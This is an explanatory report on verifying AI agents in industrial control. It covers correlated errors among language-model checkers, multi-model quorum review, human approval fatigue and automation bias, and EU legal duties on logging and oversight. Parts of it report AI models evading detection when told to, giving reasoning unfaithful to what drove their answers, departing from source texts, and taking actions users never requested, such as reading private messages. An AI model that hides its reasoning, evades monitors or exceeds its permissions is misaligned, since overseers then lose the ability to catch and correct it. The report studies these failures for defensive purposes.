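Supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avižienis at UCLA, objected that the students had not followed the usual rules for preventing shared mistakes, and that better testing would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had claimed only that independence failed for this problem and these programs, not that the method was useless. The critics may well be right that careful development leaves fewer faults, but that doesn't make the remaining faults independent, which is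 what multiplying two failure rates assumes.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

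Weak models can also make a majority vote less accurate, so the vote alone doesn't prove that the models shared errors. The 87% figure is better evidence of that. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but this isn't good evidence that the group knew more than any of its members. If each question has four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

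ρ measures whether models fail on the same questions, while the 87% measures whether models that have all failed on a question choose the same wrong answer, so the 87% can't be used as ρ in the formula. A gate's designers need ρ because a checker that can only approve or refuse can be wrong about a bad command in only one way, by approving it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models that were more accurate, and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The questions may explain part of the link with accuracy, because two good models are more likely than two poor ones to choose a wrong answer that is nearly right.

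Faulty tests can also make models look more alike than they are. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer because the test itself was flawed.

None of these tests involved commands to machines, so they can't provide a value of ρ for a plant. But they make it unreasonable to assume that ρ is zero, and they give owners a reason to choose a checker from a different developer.

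Stronger checkers are still worth having, but adding a second one may help less than it does with weaker checkers. If two checkers each miss 5% of bad commands and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, together they miss 1.2%, about a quarter of what one would miss alone. If better checkers each miss only 1% but their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 0.5%, about half of what one would miss alone.

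### Semantic Quorum Assurance

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, designed a system in which several language models must certify a change to computer infrastructure before anything carries it out. One of their examples is an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean backups in progress, and decides to delete the contents. The folder in fact holds the only copies from which the database could be restored. The command has a valid format, and the agent has permission to issue it. The system would handle the request as follows:

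1. The agent submits the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a hash-linked record of what it observed, which tools it used and why it wants the change.
2. Software gives the change a consequence score from 0 to 1.
3. The software selects reviewers, and selects more of them for a higher score. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as database administrator or security auditor. The estimated correlation between any two reviewers' errors must stay below a limit, which is stricter for riskier changes.
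4. Each reviewer examines the change in a sealed environment, using a read-only copy of the relevant system data. It votes to approve or reject, and signs its vote.
5. The software adds up the approvals, weighting each by the reviewer's authority in that field and an assurance score that draws on its past reliability. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the consequence score. A confident rejection from a reviewer in a critical role blocks the change whatever the total.
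6. A gate repeats the selection to make sure that nobody has substituted other reviewers. It also checks that the votes refer to this change, this evidence and the current state of the system. Only then does the change go ahead.

The consequence score is

R = 1 − (1 − R_b)(1 − ηU)

where U measures gaps in the evidence, η sets how much they count, and R_b is the largest of three risks: the reach of the change multiplied by the privileges it needs, its irreversibility, and the sensitivity of the data. Suppose the deletion scores 0.8 for irreversibility after scaling and less on the other two, and the gaps in the evidence make ηU equal to 0.25. The score is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. Using the largest risk instead of the average keeps an irreversible deletion near the top of the scale even if it affects only one folder.

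He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates, some modelled on public incidents. They used 100 to set the weights and estimate the correlations, and tested the system on the rest. The main results leave out ambiguous cases and cover 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, each run five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
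| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The full system approved about two unsafe changes in 600 trials. Several copies of one model did no better than a single model reviewing its own work. This fits the result in OperAItor, where a judge that used the same model as the agent did not reduce plant stops. But the copies in this test were all of a compact, fast model, while the full system could also use two of the strongest general-purpose models. Some of the drop in unsafe approvals from 21.0% to 0.3% may come from better reviewers rather than more varied ones.

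The reviewers' roles also seem to matter. When the researchers gave every reviewer a generic role, the system approved 14.8% of unsafe changes. But the researchers wrote both the roles and the scenarios. For example, one role was to review backups, and one type of unsafe change was deleting the only backup. The system might be more likely to approve an unsafe change if no reviewer's role covers the danger.

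He and Yu resampled the reviewers' votes at different levels of correlation to see how much the result depends on it. The system approved 0.1% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0, 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. This doesn't show which correlation a real deployment would have. The scenarios for estimating correlations included only 30 unsafe changes across three fields, about ten per field. A reviewer that misses 10% of unsafe changes would miss about one per field, far too few to show how often two reviewers miss the same one.

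He and Yu argue from the system's design that no change can take effect without a valid certificate, provided that every change must pass through the gate and nobody steals the signing keys or alters the register of reviewers. Their evidence that certified changes are safe is a statistical estimate, not a proof, and it needs renewing whenever the models, their instructions or the kinds of change differ from those tested. Model providers can change a model behind the same service, so the system's owners may have to repeat the tests even if they have changed nothing themselves.

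The median review took 1.45 seconds with two reviewers and 4.12 seconds with seven. Both times are fast enough for an agent that changes a setpoint every hour, but a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 82 m in 4.12 seconds. Language-model reviewers can therefore keep pace with language-model agents but not with most fast control loops. The tests covered cloud software, databases and access permissions, but no physical equipment.

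### When every checker reads the same faulty sensor

The reviewers in this system also depend on shared information. They all receive the agent's evidence, and the same software supplies their copies of the system data. If a reading is wrong at the source, seven reviewers may see the same wrong reading.

The Swedish research institute RISE tested AI agents that monitored a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill, according to the trade outlet etn.se. The agents diagnosed faults and requested actions within set limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give false values, none of the models identified the fault, and the timber was damaged without any alarm.

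Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide this kind of failure. If the sensor's error grows by 0.1 percentage points an hour, making it read too high, while the controller holds the reading at 60%, the true humidity will be close to 50% after four days, but the log will still show a steady 60%. A rule that detects sudden jumps would not flag this, and a second model reading the same log would have no more information than the first.

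If one bad command in 500 looks acceptable only because of a false reading, every checker that trusts that reading will approve it. Even with ten more such checkers, at least 1 in 500 bad commands would still get through.

The article gives neither the names nor the number of the models, so the trial can't show how common the weakness is. It also can't show whether poor reasoning or missing information caused it. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, said that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. RISE wants to give agents more context, such as where each sensor is, what it measures and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 °C may be normal in a kiln but signal serious trouble in a cooling system. Such context would help a checker recognise an absurd reading, but it might still miss a drifting sensor, which can keep giving reasonable readings under automatic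 control.

The work is part of OTTO, a project that RISE coordinates. The project is due to end in April 2029 and includes pilots in real industrial settings, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), a description by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. The pilots could provide better evidence than a simulated kiln.

### How to make a second check more independent

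A separate physical measurement would have given a checker in the kiln evidence that didn't depend on the humidity sensor. Kiln operators can weigh a sample board as it dries to work out its moisture content. If a board weighs 12 kg and would weigh 10 kg with no water in it, its moisture content is 20%. If the board is losing weight much faster than it should at 60% humidity, either the humidity reading or the drying model is wrong. The scales may fail too, but they are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time as the humidity sensor.

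Using a different method can help even when the data are the same. Suppose a language model misses 2% of the bad commands that can be detected only by arithmetic and none of those that can be detected only by reading a maintenance note, while a physical simulation does the reverse. If half the bad commands are of each kind, each checker misses 1% overall, but together they miss none, which is better than the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent. In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller showed mathematically that different development methods can have this effect if each is strong where the other is weak.

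Grosvenor and colleagues similarly argue for checking with rules and validated physics rather than a second model, which often shares the first model's training background and blind spots. They cite digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-mode concern is a fault present in every identical copy of the software, and the established defence is to vary the design. They also warn that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen. The same problem could affect a voting system that weights reviewers by past reliability, since a good record on familiar changes may give a reviewer too much influence over an unfamiliar one. Grosvenor and colleagues have a commercial interest in this view, but their argument about shared blind spots is consistent with the measurements of language models' errors.

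Fixed rules cannot replace judgement about context. In He and Yu's tests, the rules approved 34.7% of unsafe changes, because they checked the form of each request but not the evidence behind it. They also rejected the fewest safe changes. The single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes. If the two had erred independently, requiring approval from both would have let through 6.4% of unsafe changes (0.347 × 0.185). The true figure could be higher, because an unsafe change that passes the rules may be more likely to pass the model too.

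Each extra check can block good commands. Two checkers that each refuse 3% of good commands will together refuse nearly 6% if their errors are independent. Checkers whose errors are more independent together catch more bad commands but also block more good ones, so the owners need a quick way to deal with disagreements.

### Who checks the checker?

If an AI system needs a checker because nobody can verify it, a checker of the same kind needs one too. Adding a third model doesn't solve this, because that model also needs a checker, and a debate between models still needs a judge. The chain of checkers has to end in something people can verify by other means, such as a short list of limits or a set of scales they can test with a known weight. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, people can verify the gate that counts and checks the votes, but the reviewers' judgement remains open to question.

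Owners can test a checker by submitting commands they already know to be bad. If it catches all of 300 such commands, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of similar commands. They should mix the tests with ordinary work and repeat them after every model update to notice if the checker gets worse or stops working. The tests cannot cover dangers that nobody thought to include.

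Results from normal operation can fill some of that gap. He and Yu recommend comparing reviewers' votes with what happens after each change and adjusting the weights accordingly. But this works only for approved changes. Nobody finds out whether a refused change would have done harm, so a reviewer that refuses too much can keep a good record. A plant could run a sample of its refused commands in a simulator to estimate how many were safe, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on readings from the same faulty sensor.

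## Can human reviewers catch a bad decision, and do explanations help them?

When an automatic checker is unsure, or two checkers disagree, the decision usually goes to a person. Bainbridge doubted that people can supervise decisions that a machine makes better than they do. But many bad commands are easy to recognise, such as an order to delete the only backup. Researchers have found that people stop even these errors less often than most designers of human approval systems assume.

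### Attention during a long watch

Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of this problem after a request from Britain's Royal Air Force. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move in single steps around a clock-like dial and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In further experiments, people did better with shorter sessions, breaks and feedback.

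Anyone could see a double step, so the decline was in attention, not skill. A plant operator waiting for a rare bad command has a similar but probably harder task, because a bad command may look like a good one.

The decline doesn't always occur. In an experiment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men monitored a display with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours. Those with 16 targets took longer and longer to notice the signals, while those with four or eight showed no decline. But ten signals appeared every half hour, whereas a plant may go months without a dangerous command.

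### Following wrong advice

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting errors, commission and omission. Opening a valve because of a bad recommendation would be a commission error, and ignoring a rising temperature because no alarm has sounded would be an omission error.

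*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
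|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably improved the ratings in the middle column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that used a fairer baseline, their accuracy without advice. Correct advice made them more accurate than that baseline, and incorrect advice made them less accurate.

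The same review reports that people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to verify. Operators may therefore be more likely to accept a bad decision from a plant controller that balances more variables than they can follow.

Automation bias doesn't appear everywhere. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not receive one, so they don't seem to have simply copied the chatbot. But physicians who examine the patient themselves have independent evidence, and the trial did not test whether they would catch a planted error.

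### How often people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents, which write and run software, provide the most data on approvals because they often ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't mean the users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%.

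An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue.

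The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise how badly these requests worked, because it was about to replace most of them with an automatic check. Neither point explains why the testers got worse during a session.

Developers' accounts are consistent with the experiment. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents. So warning people about the danger doesn't seem to be enough.

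*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information to judge it. A few involved both. Because the reports include only failures, they can't show how often careful review prevented damage.

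### A review or a click

To review a command properly, a person needs time to examine it, information to judge it by and the power to refuse it. If any of these is missing, the approval is a formality, and a legal duty of human oversight would achieve little.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in a study that took about 11 minutes. One group had to approve or refuse every action and spent 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per action. That may be enough time to decide whether to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, but it isn't enough to work out what a new setpoint will do to a distillation column.

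More time would not help a reviewer who sees only the command. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show only the command, on one line. In OperAItor's simulated plant, the equivalent would be a request to lower the drum's level setpoint, with no mention of the leak that made lowering it dangerous.

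A reviewer can lack the power to refuse a request even when there is a "refuse" button. A reviewer who has to explain every refusal to a production manager, but never has to explain an approval, will learn to approve. Owners can look for signs of this in the log by checking how long each request stayed open, whether the reviewer looked at the evidence, and how often each reviewer refuses.

### Reasons for refusal and counterfactuals

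An explanation can supply missing information, but different explanations let a reviewer check different things. The simplest explanation is the gate's reason for refusing a change, such as "this change would bring today's total to 1.2 °C, and the limit is 1.0 °C". The reason is exact if the program reports the rule it applied, and a reviewer can compare it with the log and the written limits. It doesn't show why the commanding machine requested the change or whether the limit is sensible.

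A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change, for example: "had the pressure been 2 bar lower, the valve would have stayed shut". Suppose a controller opens a valve whenever

p + 0.05(T − 100) > 8

where p is the pressure in bar and T is the temperature in °C. At 9 bar and 120 °C the left side is 10, so the valve opens. If the pressure were 2 bar lower, the left side would be exactly 8 and the valve would stay shut. It would also stay shut if the temperature were 40 °C lower.

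Both counterfactuals are true, but neither gives the whole rule. They are mainly useful for showing how much a measurement error would matter. If the pressure sensor might read 1.2 bar too high, the decision still stands, but if it might read 3 bar too high, someone should check the sensor before opening the valve. A counterfactual can also mislead, because pressure and temperature often move together and the plant may be unable to run 40 °C cooler at the same pressure.

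Engineers can find counterfactuals for a fixed controller by running a copy of it on altered inputs. A language model may answer differently each time, so they have to run each version of the input repeatedly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

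Each investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2 and involves 5 to 15 experiments. This is cheap for a check before a system enters service or after an incident, but probably too slow for every command. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another model predict which input changes would alter the behaviour, so for now it is more reliable to change the input and observe the result.

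### Distilling a network into a readable policy

A counterfactual explains one decision. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead turned a whole neural network into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Engineers train a neural network to do the task well. They also need an estimate of the total future reward from each possible action in each situation.
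2. The network controls the machine while software records each situation and the network's chosen action.
3. The software gives each situation a weight, which is the estimated reward from the best action minus that from the worst.
4. It draws a sample of situations according to these weights and fits a decision tree to the sample.
5. The tree controls the machine, and the software adds the situations it reaches to the record, along with the action the network would have chosen in each.
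6. The software repeats steps 3 to 5 many times and keeps the tree that performs best in tests.

If the best action in one situation leads to a reward of 100 and the worst to 0, the weight is 100. If the worst action would still lead to 98, the weight is 2, and the situation appears in the sample one-fiftieth as often. Most of the tree's questions therefore cover situations where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. Step 5 is necessary because an imperfect copy will end up in situations that the network never reached.

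The weights made the decision tree much smaller. For a perfect score on the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions), while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

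A tree is also easier to verify and repair. In simplified Pong, a solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under about five seconds.

The original network did not fail on that counterexample, so the copying introduced the error. The tree is therefore a reliable explanation only if it controls the machine. If the network still controls the machine, the tree a reviewer reads may give a different decision from the network's. Cynthia Rudin made this argument more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere, and one that matches it completely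 makes the model unnecessary. She recommends using an interpretable model from the start.

Large trees are interpretable only in a weak sense. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can always trace the rules behind one action of a deep tree but can't work through the whole tree. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 possible endings. At a minute each, an engineer would need about 81 hours to read them all, compared with six and a half hours for the Pong tree. Some of these trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER doesn't find the best balance between size and performance.

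The trees lost no performance on the three simpler tasks and about 4% on the half-cheetah. Four games and simulations are too few for a general rule, and the trees worked from a few measured quantities, not camera images. Nobody has a comparable tree for a language-model agent. But many industrial controllers also work from a few measurements, so their owners can reasonably try an interpretable controller first and accept a complex one only if the measured gain justifies the extra difficulty of checking it. An interpretable controller also makes a good fallback, since a 4% loss of performance hardly matters in an emergency.

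### Written reasoning and what drove the answer

Most language-model agents can write out their reasoning before they act. A reviewer can check this text for a false reading, a misquoted procedure or a plan to do something forbidden. It is harder to tell whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it includes the factors that actually determined the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. If a hint changed a model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Across 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases. For sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, the average was 53.9%. Similarly, an operator's remark that "it's usually the pump" could sway an agent that then cites only flow readings.

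In a simpler keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A plant that logs only the agent's final explanation would therefore lose much of the useful evidence. The exact rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same texts gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Position* (2026) proposes testing an agent's stated reasoning with a counterfactual. If an agent wrote that it reduced the feed because the temperature was 95 °C, reviewers can run it again with a reading of 85 °C. If it still reduces the feed, the temperature was probably not decisive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. Reviewers may therefore learn more from the reasoning behind a difficult calculation than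 from the reasoning behind an easy choice.

Reasoning can also make a departure from instructions look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which models had to work faithfully from a source text. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude model produced reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning that it had done so. A reviewer who sees an agent's reasoning but not the procedure it was supposed to follow could easily miss either problem.

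Newer models may be harder to check in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers were less able to detect what it was doing from its written reasoning. The model's system card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In tests where Astra was told to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

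OpenAI stressed that its concern rests largely on such tests, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. A model may behave better on average and still be harder to catch when it misbehaves. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Future designs may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same part of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without producing text. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further. A plant that relies on a model's written reasoning should therefore retest whether that reasoning is faithful whenever the model changes.

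### Do explanations help people refuse?

Even a faithful explanation does little for safety if people still accept the bad command. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

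Suppose such a system gives 1,000 recommendations and 900 are correct. Explanations would lead people to follow about 42 more of the correct ones, but people would override only about 38 to 40 of the 100 wrong ones with or without explanations. The explanations would therefore improve overall accuracy without helping people catch the wrong recommendations, which is the purpose of a safety review.

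Other kinds of conversation with the model have a similar effect. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested models that asked the user clarifying questions before responding. The questions raised acceptance of correct responses from 61% to 76% and of incorrect ones from 39% to 52%, so people became more trusting without becoming much better at telling good responses from bad.

Showing the model's reasoning may have the same drawback. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) finds that people judged more answers correct when they saw the reasoning or a summary of it. Participants earned a bonus for accurate judgements, but 41.9% of the answers they judged correct after reading the full reasoning were wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers a possible explanation, finding that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion and that they often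 overlooked flaws in the reasoning.

Explanations that point to evidence have done better. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations quoted relevant passages and described how each affected the verdict. People who saw them relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. This is a modest result because it does not show that the explanations helped people catch errors, and a system could still select its quotations misleadingly.

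Explanations can also draw attention away from other information. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small eye-tracking study, participants welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but less time looking at the schedule. Their acceptance of the advice didn't change significantly. A plant operator who reads an agent's explanation may similarly spend less time looking at the pressure gauge.

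### Review designs with evidence behind them

The strongest result favours letting software screen commands before people see them. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that human testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

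Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. The dangerous commands were planted, so the experiment could not show whether a classifier misses mistakes that an agent from the same developer tends to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

Screening lets reviewers spend more time on each command they check and still finish sooner. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands. At eight seconds each, a person would need about 22 hours to click through them all. If software selected 100 for review, the person could spend five minutes on each and finish in just over eight hours.

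But selecting the right commands doesn't guarantee that people will refuse them. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The table compares three ways of handling permission.

| Design | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
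| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. Users who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Users may have welcomed some of these actions, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport. Participants in all three groups still reported a strong sense of control, so an operator's confidence in a review process is poor evidence that it works.

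A gate should therefore refuse known dangers, leaving people to decide only the cases that need judgement. Where possible, people should review a plan instead of each step. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. This shows that they pay attention to plans, but they may reject many as a matter of taste, so it doesn't show that they catch dangers. The gate must still check that each later command stays within the approved plan.

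Reviewers may also do better if they have to think before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such as by asking people to decide first. Participants relied less on wrong advice than people given ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A plant that chooses its review screen by operator preference may therefore pick a less effective one.

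Mackworth's results support short watches, regular breaks and quick feedback. The plant can provide that feedback by sending reviewers test commands, like those used for AI checkers, and telling them at once whether they caught each one. The tests also measure the catch rate of the plant's own reviewers, which is more useful than an estimate based on radiologists or programmers.

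## What do laws and safety standards require?

Laws and safety standards make some checks compulsory, or at least expected, though owners can choose many others. These rules call for owners and manufacturers to record what a machine does, let people intervene, check certain commands before execution, and keep safeguards independent of the machine they guard. The duties differ greatly between sectors, and in December 2026 several of the newest did not yet apply.

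### Which machines the EU AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes National Law Review's example of critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

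Even then, an agent that adjusts a chemical plant's setpoints might not count as high-risk. The infrastructure category covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants in general. The agent might fall under the rules for a product such as pressure equipment, but only if the agent is a safety component of that product and the product needs an outside assessment.

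Under the Omnibus, AI used only for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" or automation is not a safety component, but AI is one if its failure would endanger health and safety. If an independent shutdown system would stop the plant safely whatever the agent did, the owner could argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody, so the Act's logging and oversight duties don't apply. That reading rewards good engineering, but it leaves the agent unregulated because one of the plant's last defences is expected to work.

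Older designs get a further exemption. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the rules start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A controller first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years. It is less clear whether retraining its neural network would count as a significant change, and for a learned controller the answer may matter more than the starting date.

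### Recording what the machine did

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

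A plant agent's developer gets no such list. The agent's log might satisfy Article 12 without showing what authority the agent had or the measured effect of a command. The article also does not require a hash chain or any other protection against editing.

Under *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk AI must keep its logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 19 sets a similar duty for providers, the companies that supply the system. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare intrusion. But if an agent runs on its supplier's computers, the plant may control only a small part of the record.

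The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", manufacturers must make it possible to record the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. For safety software in general, the machine must keep a log of interventions and uploaded software versions for five years. Both records exist only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The rule gives injured workers no right to see them. Manufacturers may also dispute whether a network that stops learning before installation counts as self-evolving.

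On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in road vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that each vehicle must store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight.

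The treaty behind such regulations gives countries six months to object, so the regulation seems more likely to enter into force in early 2027 than about a month after its adoption, the timing UN News expected.

While the regulation was still a draft, a working group agreed that vehicles should record images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafters changed the recording specifications again in June. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 140 m in seven seconds, so the images would usually show what it faced before a collision. They could easily miss the start of a slower failure, such as the one on Flight 72, where the false data began two minutes before the aircraft pitched down.

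### Letting a person intervene

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

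The last item assumes that such a state exists. On an aircraft in flight, the stop button would have to hand control to a fallback controller.

Some critics think the whole article assumes an ability people may lack. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people come to trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice their failures, so a more capable system is harder to supervise. This adds to Bainbridge's argument, because the operator becomes less attentive just as the decisions become harder to judge.

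Article 14 doesn't say that a person must judge every decision, and the criticism would be stronger if it did. It allows providers to build oversight measures into the machine, and those measures must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. A provider could reasonably propose a gate that refuses commands known to be dangerous and sends only unusual ones to a person, but it would still have to show that the person can handle those commands.

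The law also divides responsibility for automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of it, while the organisations using the system must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this division does not match the causes of the bias. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning but can't assign another operator to the night shift.

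The same paper argues that authorities probably could not prove that automation bias had occurred, since they would often need to know the correct, unbiased decision. Perhaps nobody knows the best setpoint for a complex plant. Authorities could still plant obvious errors and see whether people catch them.

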